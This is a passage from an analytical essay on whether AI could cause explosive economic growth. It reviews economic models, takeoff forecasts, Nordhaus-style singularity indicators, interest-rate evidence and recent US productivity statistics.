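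He reads the slow case as implying that machines able to do general human labour will arrive in the 2040s or later, instead of around 2030. He thinks this difference explains nearly all of the disagreement about growth. This makes the dispute unusually easy to settle, because we will know in a few years whether robots can do most physical jobs. His case for 2030 is thin, though. He argues that robots' software now mainly needs more computation and data, and that the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering. Jones gives driverless cars as a warning, since people still do most of the driving more than twenty years after driverless cars raced in a 2005 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

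In *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Tom Cunningham makes a similar complaint about bottleneck models in general. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task a person can, including physical work through a robot. By this definition, AGI has not arrived if some task still needs a human, so a model in which human bottlenecks keep growth modest is one in which AGI is decades away. He asks why economists are so confident that it is.

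This is fair, because Jones and Tonetti's only evidence for the date is the historical pace of automation, and ten times that pace would give a very different forecast. But Cunningham's conclusion follows almost entirely from his definition. The definition doesn't settle whether AI will learn to do the last few tasks two years or forty years after it can do most of the others, and that interval determines how gradually growth rises.

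### Slow adoption in a fast-growing economy

Delay might seem to guarantee a gradual rise. Cunningham replies with an example in which AGI doubles the economy's potential output every year, but firms and households close only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output each year. At that rate they would need twenty years to close half of a fixed gap. Working the example through year by year gives:

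| Year | Potential output | Actual output | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 1.04 | 3.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.14 | 10% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.38 | 21% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.89 | 37% |
| 5 | 32 | 2.94 | 56% |

Growth is explosive by the fourth year, even though the economy is using less than an eighth of its potential. The gap between actual and potential output is so large that closing a small fraction of it adds a lot of output.

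The example shows that slow adoption does not by itself rule out explosive growth. But it assumes that people keep closing the same fraction of the gap however wide it gets, and no economy has ever been in that position. The delay with electricity was different, because a better motor did not make an old factory wear out sooner. If every firm needed ten years to reorganise before it gained anything, growth would not speed up for ten years, however large the potential gains.

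### How quickly AI could take over the remaining tasks

The best direct evidence on the pace of AI progress covers office work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI improves in sudden jumps on a few tasks at a time (crashing waves) or steadily on many tasks at once (rising tides). It uses more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, and finds mostly rising tides. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they succeeded at more than 70%. If the trend continues, success rates for just good enough work will reach 88–97% on most text-based tasks by 2030.

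If AI improves steadily in this way, people who test it should see large changes coming, but output need not rise steadily. Suppose a firm can do without a person on a task only once AI succeeds 95% of the time. If AI is improving on thousands of tasks at once, many of them could pass that level within a year or two of each other. Broad, steady improvement would then automate more work in a short period than a series of narrow breakthroughs would. However, the study covers only text tasks, so it doesn't show when machines will be able to do physical work such as rewiring old houses.

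In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, if AGI arrives by 2100. He gives a probability of about 25% that it takes less than a year, about 50% that it takes less than three years, and about 80% that it takes less than ten. He expects a fast transition partly because AI will probably automate much of AI research before it automates a fifth of the economy.

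We can combine these times with the formulas above. If half of all tasks are cognitive, the share left to people falls from 90% to 50%. With σ at ½, output rises 3.2-fold if everyone moves to the remaining tasks and 1.8-fold if nobody does. That is annual growth of 48% or 22% over three years, and 12% or 6% over ten. Davidson's times refer to what AI can do, so any delay in using it would lower these rates. His median guess still implies that growth could go from normal to unprecedented within four years.

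Charles Jones also worked on the Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030, which the first section mentioned. In those, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, do not infer the pace of automation from history. They choose it, and then calculate what follows for the United States:

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
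| Gain in productivity on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 120% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

All three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 readings and diverge almost entirely after 2027. In the extreme scenario, someone looking at the 2026 growth figures could therefore reasonably conclude that nothing unusual was happening, even though growth would reach 15% less than four years later.

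The extreme scenario does not depend on AI speeding up science. In that scenario, automated research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, because the physical parts of research remain a bottleneck. Korinek and colleagues say their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, so this estimate is probably too low.

The same scenario is also a useful check on Erdil and Besiroglu's formula. With 30% of tasks automated and the same σ of ½, output roughly doubles under the formula, whereas Korinek and colleagues get an increase of about a third. Their model assumes that AI only about doubles productivity on the tasks it affects, and that displaced workers have trouble changing occupations, which leaves 18% of cognitive workers unemployed in 2030. Both assumptions seem more realistic than unlimited machines and instant retraining. Their work shows that a sudden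 rise is consistent with fairly standard economics, but it doesn't show that one is likely, because they give no probabilities.

### A slow doubling before a fast one

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects very fast growth eventually, has long argued that growth will rise gradually first. He expects very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI, probably by several years. The first might raise growth to 50% a year and the second to 100%. He therefore predicted that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one.

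A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. Growth of 30%, Davidson's threshold, doubles output in 2.6 years, so by the same rule a doubling within about ten and a half years should come first. That requires average growth of nearly 7% a year, whereas at 3% world output grows by only a little over a third in that time. If Christiano's rule is right, explosive growth can begin only after some years of growth well above today's rate.

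AI Impacts, a research group, checked the rule against estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. The rule appears to have failed only between 4000 and 3000 BCE and, most likely, at some point in the six thousand years before that. The Industrial Revolution did not break it. The rule appears to have held for the last five thousand years, but the estimates for most of that period are poor. Growth also depended on population for nearly all of that time, and a population cannot double in a year, though a stock of machines perhaps could.

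The rule also gives less warning than it seems to. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. AI's part can grow steadily for years while it is too small to affect the total. Once it is as large as the rest, GDP rises sharply, even though progress in the laboratory was slow.

A reply to the post calculates what happens if AI can fully replace people and its output triples every year. The table adds ordinary growth of 3% a year in what people produce:

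| Year | AI's share of world output | World output, starting from 100 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 4% |
| 1 | 4% | 106 | 6% |
| 2 | 11% | 117 | 11% |
| 3 | 26% | 145 | 24% |
| 4 | 50% | 222 | 53% |
| 5 | 74% | 447 | 101% |

Output more than doubles in the first four years and then doubles again in the fifth, so this economy satisfies Christiano's rule. Yet growth rises from 6% to 53% in three years. A government that waited for two good years of data before accepting that growth was accelerating would have about a year left before growth passed 50%.

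If AI's output grew tenfold every year, the rule would fail, because world output would rise by only about a quarter in the four years before the year in which it doubled. The world's AI computing power has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, which is slow enough for the rule to hold, but better software could make AI's output grow faster than that. The example also treats AI and people as perfect substitutes. While human bottlenecks remain, AI's work adds less to output than the table shows, and more of the rise comes late.

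Christiano and the sceptics agree that growth should rise gradually before it explodes, but Christiano counts a rise over a few years as gradual. The objection from computers works only if the rise takes decades, since otherwise the flat growth of 1970 to 2019 would not be evidence about the 2030s.

### Growth as a late signal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks it is a mistake to use economic growth to measure how close powerful AI is. He focuses instead on the point of no return, after which people can no longer change how the arrival of AI turns out. He argues that this point could come well before or well after growth accelerates, and will probably come before. GDP measures what firms across the economy have already produced and sold. If a company used its best systems mainly to build better ones, the national accounts would show little more than some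 spending on chips and electricity.

He also expects that superintelligent AI, once it exists, would soon double world output in a year or less. Christiano's four-year doubling would come first only if weaker systems had long enough to spread through the economy and double it, which they will not have if capabilities advance faster than firms can reorganise. On this view, the slow adoption that sceptics stress makes GDP a worse warning, because it delays the visible effects of AI more than it delays AI itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone, has described his main expectation as growth of about 5% a year until that happens, with no explosive growth beforehand.

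Christiano disagrees because he considers growth a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages. Weapons, chips and power stations are all output, so if a group could make far more of them than its rivals, its production would probably show up in the statistics. This argument is persuasive for advantages that depend on large-scale production, but less so for harm that requires very little. Jones, an economist who expects slow growth, gives Kokotajlo some support on this point. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he argues that weak links may bring the dangers of AI forward even as they hold back its benefits, because an economy must strengthen nearly all its links to grow much faster, while someone who wants to do damage has to break only one. His example is someone using an AI that is superhuman at programming to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

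Some benefits might also barely show up in GDP. Conversable Economist suggests that better health from AI-assisted research could matter more to people than any rise in output.

Kokotajlo's argument implies that ordinary growth is weak evidence about how close powerful AI is. It does not make explosive growth more likely, and someone who accepts it cannot cite a small rise in growth as confirmation either. Unlike the growth models, the argument also assumes that a few AI systems could be decisive while most of the economy still runs as before. A person can reject that assumption and still accept that growth might rise from 3% to 30% within four or five years, as in the examples above.

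## Signs that should appear before national growth does

If GDP responds late, other statistics may change earlier. As an economy approaches full automation, a larger share of income should go to the owners of machines, and a larger share of spending should go to computing. Interest rates should probably rise too. Several economists have tried to turn these expectations into tests.

### Nordhaus's tests

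The best-known attempt is *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) by the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus, which uses "singularity" for a point after which progress in computing and AI makes growth rise steeply. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation from an earlier version of the paper. In it, the number of workers is fixed, machines improve by 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between workers and information capital (computers and software) is 1.25. Growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation never changes.

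Growth accounting shows why. If workers are fixed in number, output growth equals the machines' share of income, s, times the sum of the machines' improvement (10%) and the growth in their quantity. If the quantity of machines grows as fast as output, this becomes:

growth of output = 10% × s / (1 − s)

Capital's share of income should climb for years before growth becomes explosive. Growth is 3.3% a year when machines' share of income is a quarter, 10% when it is half, and 30% when it is three-quarters. That share keeps rising as machines get better because the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1.

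Nordhaus derived several predictions of this kind and compared them with US data up to about 2014. Summaries of his work group the tests differently, and Davidson counts seven. These are the main variables:

| Variable | Expected as a singularity approaches | US record to about 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of replacing labour with capital (σ) | Above 1 | Most estimates at 1 or below |
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | Slowed down |
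| Real wages | Rise faster and faster | No acceleration |
| Price of capital goods | Falls quickly | Fell slowly, except for computers |
| Capital relative to output | Rises, and accelerates | Fell slowly |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Rose slowly |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Rose slowly |

Rising wages are one of these signs because each worker in the model has more and better machines to work with. Pay rises even though workers receive a smaller share of total income, because that total is much larger.

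Davidson counts five of the seven tests as evidence against a coming singularity. In the other two, the measures were moving toward one, but so slowly that extending the trends put explosive growth at around 2100. Some results were slightly more favorable for information technology alone, but they still gave no sign of explosive growth within a few decades.

### How much warning the tests give

Davidson lowered his estimate of the chance of explosive growth before 2040 but hardly changed his estimate for 2050 to 2100. He expected Nordhaus's variables to move before GDP does, but after sales of machine-learning products, which were still tiny in 2014. He did not know how many years of warning to expect.

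Even his conclusion about 2040 may be too strong. Davidson later thought it likely that AI would take less than ten years to go from a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them. If so, explosive growth could still arrive in the late 2030s, even given the 2014 data.

One of the five unfavourable results, the ratio of capital to output, may not be evidence. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which updates Nordhaus's work, leaves it out because it is unclear which way the ratio should move. The ratio might rise if machines accumulate before they raise output much. But once machines do all the work, output is A times the stock of machines, as in Trammell and Korinek's equation. The ratio is then 1/A, which falls as machines improve.

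*Are we approaching the singularity*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts the tests as evidence against a singularity soon. Its author would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 at probably less than half, based only on economic arguments like these. The author doubts some details of the model, such as the persistently slow growth of physical capital, but does not think these details change the conclusion.

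### The same tests in 2026

Philip Trammell, Erik Brynjolfsson and Connacher Murphy run the Stanford tracker. They kept three of Nordhaus's indicators and added others, including energy use and interest rates. Their ratings on 1 July 2026 were:

| Evidence for a transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
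| Neutral | Growth of output, labour productivity and TFP; energy consumption; two measures of how much of a product's price goes to capital |

The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present", even though it rated the evidence from two indicators "strong". For each indicator, the researchers fit a trend to data that typically run from 1997 to 2019, and simulate how far the indicator might have drifted by chance from its 2010 level. A recent value in the top 5% of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one in the next 15% as mild. Since the comparison is with 2010, an indicator can earn a strong rating just by continuing an old upward trend, as both of these did. Their ratings show that the economy is still moving in the direction Nordhaus described, but not that AI has made it move faster.

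We would expect about one indicator in five to be rated mild or strong by chance, which is two or three of the twelve. Six were, but several of the indicators measure nearly the same thing and so tend to move together.

The rating for information equipment is somewhat suspect, because this equipment's share of all business equipment has only recently returned to its level of the early 2000s, and productivity growth slowed after the share was last that high.

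In his interview with Epoch AI, Trammell called capital's share the most robust of Nordhaus's signs, but he compared the method to a weather forecaster looking out of the window to see whether it is raining. The method would give the least warning if AI first improved itself in software and only later affected the rest of the economy. If automation spreads through ordinary businesses first, he thinks we could learn a good deal in advance from several indicators starting to rise together.

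### Labour's falling share of output

Output that does not go to capital goes to labour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that workers received 52.7% of the output of US businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947.

Labour's share falls when pay per hour grows more slowly than output per hour. Over the previous year, output per hour rose by 2.4%, while pay per hour rose by 0.7% after inflation. If the prices of what businesses sell rose about as fast as consumer prices, this 1.7-point gap reduced labour's share by roughly 0.9 percentage points.

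Labour's share is falling, as Nordhaus's model predicts and as we would expect if machines were replacing workers. The wage figure fits less well, because real pay should also be accelerating, and 0.7% growth is slow. The fall in labour's share is also gradual. If it continued at 0.9 points a year, capital's share would rise from about 47% to 75% only in the late 2050s.

Labour's share can also fall for many other reasons, and it has trended downwards since about 1980, long before AI could do much. Fair Observer blames weaker unions, global competition for jobs, outsourcing, and a shift from durable factories to digital equipment that soon loses its value. The shift to digital equipment can mislead people, because firms that buy more of it need more of their output just to replace what becomes obsolete. Labour's share then falls even if nobody is getting richer at the workers' expense. Economic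 Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) also lists how fast equipment wears out among the questions to settle before concluding that AI will drive labour's share to zero.

Profits are also volatile. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that US non-financial corporations' profit per unit of output rose 18.7% in a year. Part of that gain may disappear if pay catches up, as it often does after output rises quickly.

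Automation can move income from workers to owners without raising output much. If millions of firms bought machines that cost as much as the workers they replaced, labour's share would drop and total factor productivity would stay the same. A fall in labour's share is close to a necessary condition for explosive growth through automation, but it's far from sufficient.

### Following the money down the supply chain

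Trammell has proposed a more specific indicator, the network-adjusted capital share, which is the share of a product's price that goes to owners of capital anywhere in its supply chain. Suppose a café sells a coffee for $5. It pays $1 to its staff, keeps $1 for its owners and spends $3 on beans, cups and electricity. The suppliers divide that $3 between their own workers, owners and suppliers, and so on down the chain. If half of the $3 eventually goes to owners of capital, they and the café's owners receive $2.50 in total, so the coffee's network-adjusted capital share is 50%. Official tables of what each industry buys from the others allow the same calculation for the whole economy.

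A product with a share of 100% would need no human work anywhere in its supply chain. As Trammell puts it, everyone on earth could die and the machines would keep making it. He would especially like to know whether this is happening with computer chips. Fully automated chip production could drive the automation of everything else, which would make it a leading indicator.

So far the share has barely moved. For chips, it was about half in every year with data, though the US government publishes figures that detailed only every five years. In Stanford's July update, the share was flat or slightly falling for electronics as a whole, and the highest share in any industry was below its peak from earlier this century.

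This is fairly good evidence that factories able to reproduce themselves were not yet affecting the American economy. It is weaker evidence about other countries, and Trammell admits he should have looked at Japan, where many industries are more automated. The indicator could also give a false alarm, because profits count as income from capital. A chip company with little competition could raise the share by charging more, without adding any machines.

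### Investment in AI and the revenue it brings in

Rising investment is one of the earliest signs we could expect, since firms have to build data centres before earning anything from them. Nvidia's computing products alone were bringing in about $148 billion a year in 2025. This was about half a percent of US GDP, though many buyers were abroad and the figure leaves out buildings and power. Fortune reported that Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in its November 2026 securities filing. That is nearly 3% of a year's US GDP, although the company will spread it over a longer period. The economist Jason Furman expects data centre construction to become one of the largest peacetime investment booms in US history.

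These sums are still small compared with what explosive growth would need. In Erdil and Besiroglu's simple model, growth passes 30% a year only if the economy invests about a fifth of its income in digital workers.

Investment also reflects investors' expectations, which may be wrong. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) describes a model by Wachter and Wachter in which large technology companies' spending, together with industry forecasts, implies high expected GDP growth, but with great uncertainty. Businesses also spent heavily on computers in the late 1990s, and the productivity boom of those years was over by 2004.

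Revenue is stronger evidence, because customers have decided the product is worth paying for. Davidson discussed the objection that if world growth were about to reach 30% a year, some sector with the potential to dominate the economy should already be growing that fast, just as manufacturing grew quickly before the Industrial Revolution showed up in GDP. He found this partly convincing. No such sector existed in 2021, so he became somewhat sceptical of explosive growth within the next two decades.

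That concession is now out of date. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the same filing, and AI can in principle contribute to nearly any kind of work. The absence of a fast-growing sector is therefore a much weaker argument than it was in 2021.

But a small sector can boom without changing the economy. Anthropic's revenue runs at $68 billion a year, or about 0.06% of world output. It would have to double between seven and eight times to reach 10%, which would take a little over three years at the latest quarterly growth rate of 47%. But that rate has fallen sharply from 144% one quarter earlier, and two quarters are too few to tell where it will settle.

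Revenue also overstates what a company adds to GDP. Many of Anthropic's customers are businesses that use AI to make something else, and GDP does not count those sales separately from the final product. The company pays others for most of its computing, and it made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter. Some of its revenue replaces money that customers would have spent on other software or on staff.

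Like AI today, the computer industry grew extremely fast in the late 1990s, but computers' share of business income peaked at 4.3% around 2000. AI will have departed from this pattern if its share of total spending keeps rising well past that peak while its price falls. Its share is still far too small to tell whether this will happen.

### How much paid work AI can do

The most direct sign of coming automation is the range of work that AI can do, whether or not firms are using it yet. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to complete, and measures how often the agent's work is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at that time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for its Claude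 Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The share of freelance projects that the best AI agent could not do as well as a professional fell from 97.5% to 58.7% in thirteen months, a drop of about 40%. With σ at 0.3, growth of 30% a year would require firms to automate only about 17% of the remaining human tasks each year. If progress on these projects were typical of the whole economy, and firms adopted AI as soon as it could do the work, automation would already be fast enough for explosive growth.

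Neither condition holds. The index covers only work that someone can do remotely on a computer. And when an agent succeeds on 41% of projects, a person still has to find out which ones succeeded, so a client who has to check every result may save little.

The weak-link formula gives a rough idea of how much output this could add. If remote cognitive work earns a third of GDP, as Jones and Tonetti assume, and AI could do 41% of it perfectly and without limit, then AI could do about 14% of the economy's work, measured by what it earns. Output would rise by 16% with σ at ½ and by 7% with σ at 0.3, if nobody changed jobs. Spread over ten years, these gains would add about 1.5 and 0.6 percentage points a year to growth, respectively. So a sixteenfold rise in the index is consistent with ordinary GDP growth, even if we take the index at face value.

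The speed of improvement matters more to the dispute about gradual growth than the level reached. A sceptic who inferred from the 2.5% in 2025 that AI was decades away from doing most freelance work would have been proved wrong within about a year. It would be equally hasty to assume that AI will need only another year for the 59% of projects it still fails, since those are probably harder.

### Real interest rates

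Bond markets offer another possible sign. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a 2023 forum post that if transformative AI were near, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) should be high. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and more reason to borrow. Lenders can then demand more. The same happens if people expect AI to kill them, since there is no point in saving for a future that they won't see. In a simple form, the standard theory is:

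real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction

Here γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With γ at 1 and impatience at 1%, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and certain growth of 30% gives 31%. Actual real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. Chow and his co-authors suggested that investors may be right that transformative AI is unlikely within that time, or may be badly underestimating how soon it will come.

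*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) supports the theory with data from many countries, showing that real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. Andrews and Farboodi point out that earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, found only a modest or even negative link.

Low long-term interest rates are strong evidence against near-certainty of explosive growth, but only weak evidence against moderate odds of it. Suppose investors see a 50% chance that within 30 years they will be either dead or so rich that a bond no longer matters to them. They will value a payment due in 30 years at half of what they otherwise would, which raises the yearly yield by only about 2.3 percentage points. A 10% chance raises it by 0.35 points, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of the many other things that move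 interest rates. Low long-term rates are therefore compatible with a forecast like Davidson's of a more than 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100.

Andrews and Farboodi studied how US government bond yields changed, rather than their level, around 30 major releases of AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors expected better AI to speed up growth. The falls came mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The pattern held when the economists dropped up to three releases, and when they controlled for other economic news.

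In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, an average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. The model can't distinguish between these explanations, or between good and bad extremes. An earlier version of the paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), shows that "doom" and "bliss" have identical effects on bond prices because money stops mattering in both.

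Taken literally, these numbers are hard to believe. If the effects lasted, thirty releases would have cut expected growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which is most of rich countries' normal growth, so either the effects wear off or the model is too simple.

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built two models that give opposite answers about interest rates, which shows how much the prediction depends on the model. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete for wealth before AI arrives because wealth will determine who controls the AI labour. This competition pushes one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without it. His later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), distinguishes between kinds of household, and the safe interest rate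 falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. Andrews and Farboodi explain how this can happen: good news about AI enriches people who own shares, while the people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. They add that wealthy owners of AI may save much of their gains and that faster growth could make government debt safer, either of which would lower yields.

A further problem with treating growth as a single number, raised in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Trammell's work on new goods suggests one way this could matter. If AI led to pills that greatly extended life, an extra dollar might be worth more in a rich future than it is today, and people would want to save for that future.

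The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now counts the ten-year real interest rate as mild evidence of a transformation. In June it rated the same indicator neutral, even though it described rates the same way, as elevated but not decisively unusual. The change in rating is weak evidence, because in theory the approach of powerful AI could push rates up or down, and government borrowing can also raise them. The reaction of bond prices to new AI models is more informative. It suggests that investors think AI could matter for the whole economy, but not that they expect explosive growth.

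## Whether AI shows in productivity figures so far

Bond yields and spending on data centres reflect what investors expect AI to do. By late 2026 people had used ChatGPT and similar tools at work for four years, so economists could also look for effects in the productivity figures. American productivity is growing faster than in the 2010s, but economists disagree about how much of the improvement comes from AI.

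### The newest national figures

In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the rise over the year at 2.4%. It had first estimated the quarterly figure at 3.6% and the yearly figure at 2.1%, the number reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

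An annual rate is the growth we would see if productivity rose equally fast for four quarters. The actual rise in the third quarter was 1.2%, and the revision added only about 0.3% to the level of output per hour. Annual rates therefore make small errors look large. They also vary widely between quarters. The first-quarter rate was 0.3%, which Quartz (2026) reports was down from a first estimate of 0.8%, while half of the year's gain came in the third quarter.

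Some of that quarter's strength may reflect timing, because output includes goods that businesses have made but not yet sold. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) found that the main difference from the previous quarter was a rise in these unsold stocks.

Averages over several years are more reliable:

| Period | Growth of output per hour, % a year |
|---|---|
| 1947–2026 | 2.2 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 |
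| 2019–2026 | 2.3 |

Output per hour is now about 5% higher than it would have been if growth had stayed at 1.5% a year after 2019. That is a substantial gain, but it only brings growth back to its average since 1947. For the business sector as a whole, the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) gives growth of 2.5% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 3.3% during the computer boom from 1996 to 2004.

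Manufacturing has contributed almost nothing to the recovery. Its output per hour fell by 0.1% over the latest year and has grown by only 0.3% a year since 2019. We might expect this if office software were behind the recovery, but services are also where statisticians find output hardest to measure.

Productivity is output per hour, so revising the count of hours changes it. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figures for hours worked in 2024 and 2025 and left output unchanged. This raised productivity growth in each affected quarter and helped raise the average since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. The new count may miss some people, according to the Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears*. The revision relies on unemployment insurance records, which require names and Social Security numbers and so leave out unauthorised immigrants. If the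 count missed 1% of all hours, measured output per hour would be about 1% too high.

### Working harder or working better

Output per hour can rise without better technology. A hotel that fills more rooms produces more with the same building and staff, as does a factory that runs its machines longer. The San Francisco Fed estimates utilisation, meaning how intensively businesses use their workers and equipment, and subtracts the change in utilisation from TFP growth.

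These figures come from San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), last updated in August. All are annual rates in per cent for the whole business sector:

| Quarter | Output per hour | TFP | Utilisation | TFP after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, third | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 2025, fourth | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2026, first | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.3 | −2.1 |
| 2026, second | 1.2 | −0.3 | 1.9 | −2.2 |
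| *Average* | *2.0* | *1.1* | *1.5* | *−0.4* |

By this measure, American businesses became slightly less efficient over the year, and unadjusted TFP rose only because they worked their people and machines harder. Output grew faster than TFP partly because businesses had about 3% more capital. The figures for single quarters can't be taken literally, since they imply that technology started getting worse at 2% a year in January 2026. But the average for the year is hard to reconcile with a large gain from AI, though the strong third quarter, which came after the update, could change that.

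Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, reached the same conclusion in an analysis described in Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* (2026). He found that output per hour had risen by 2.5% in a year while TFP had hardly changed. He attributes the rise in output per hour to firms making fuller use of factories, hotel rooms and computer servers they already owned.

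The servers complicate his explanation. If a company's AI chips were idle last year and are busy this year because customers want more AI, the gain comes from AI, but the adjustment counts it as higher utilisation and removes it. The adjusted figure could therefore miss part of what AI adds, though servers are too small a share of the economy's capital for this to hide a very large effect.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that sorts the past into periods of high and low productivity growth and estimates which kind the United States is in now. With data through the end of 2025, the model gave a 57% chance of a high-growth period based on output per hour, but only 21% based on adjusted total factor productivity (TFP).

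A similar gap opened around mid-1996, when output per hour began to pull away from TFP. When the economists gave the model only the data up to 1997, its result was also uncertain, but the boom turned out to be real. This is a fair reason not to dismiss the recent figures, though it is only one case. A high-growth period in this model means something like the late 1990s, so even a 100% probability of being in one would imply growth of around 3% a year.

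### Brynjolfsson, Slok and Furman

Two economists disagreed in the same week of February 2026 about what much the same data showed. Erik Brynjolfsson, who developed the productivity J-curve with Rock and Syverson, wrote in the *Financial Times* that the AI take-off was finally visible (summarised in Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The US government had just cut its estimate of the jobs employers added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy had kept growing at a healthy pace. Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. He concluded that firms were starting to see returns on their earlier investment in AI.

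Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, wrote in *Waiting for the AI J-Curve* that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data," adapting Solow's remark about computers. He found no sign of it in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. He thought a J-curve might explain this, but he wasn't sure.

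Brynjolfsson said that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth. Two weak quarters and one very strong one have followed. Productivity grew 2.4% over the latest year, which is still well above the old average but slightly below his figure for 2025, so the improvement has lasted but has not increased.

A larger gap in his argument is that he shows productivity grew quickly, then attributes the increase to AI because AI is the obvious candidate. Slok's argument has the opposite weakness. He would expect to see AI's effect in the national figures, but a contribution of a few tenths of a point a year could easily be hidden by the revisions. Imas (2026), in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, had written that the gains in particular tasks were not yet visible nationally, but changed his mind in March after the upward revision.

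Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, separates two effects that people often confuse. Building data centres creates demand for concrete, chips and electricians, even if nobody ever finds a use for the AI. Using AI can raise what the economy is able to produce, and only this second effect is a gain in productivity.

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) measures the first with a simulation on the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About three-quarters of this extra spending went on imports, which add nothing to American output, so the building boom raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The accompanying stock market boom made shareholders richer and more willing to spend, and the two booms together raised the level of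 GDP by about 0.6%. That increase was spread over more than two years, so it added only about a quarter of a percentage point a year to growth. Both effects would reverse if the building boom ended and share prices fell back.

The simulation leaves out any gain from using AI. Furman believes that such gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

By November, Slok had become more positive about AI's role in growth, though his reason concerned demand. Kotlikoff (2026), in *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI*, introduces an interview with him by calling AI essentially the only driver of US growth in recent years, through investment and share prices. Furman's figures suggest that this claim is far too strong once we subtract imports. They also explain why the AI boom people see all around them shows up so little in GDP.

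### When growth picked up, and in which industries

If AI caused the pickup in productivity growth, the pickup should have started after firms began using AI and been largest in the industries that use it most.

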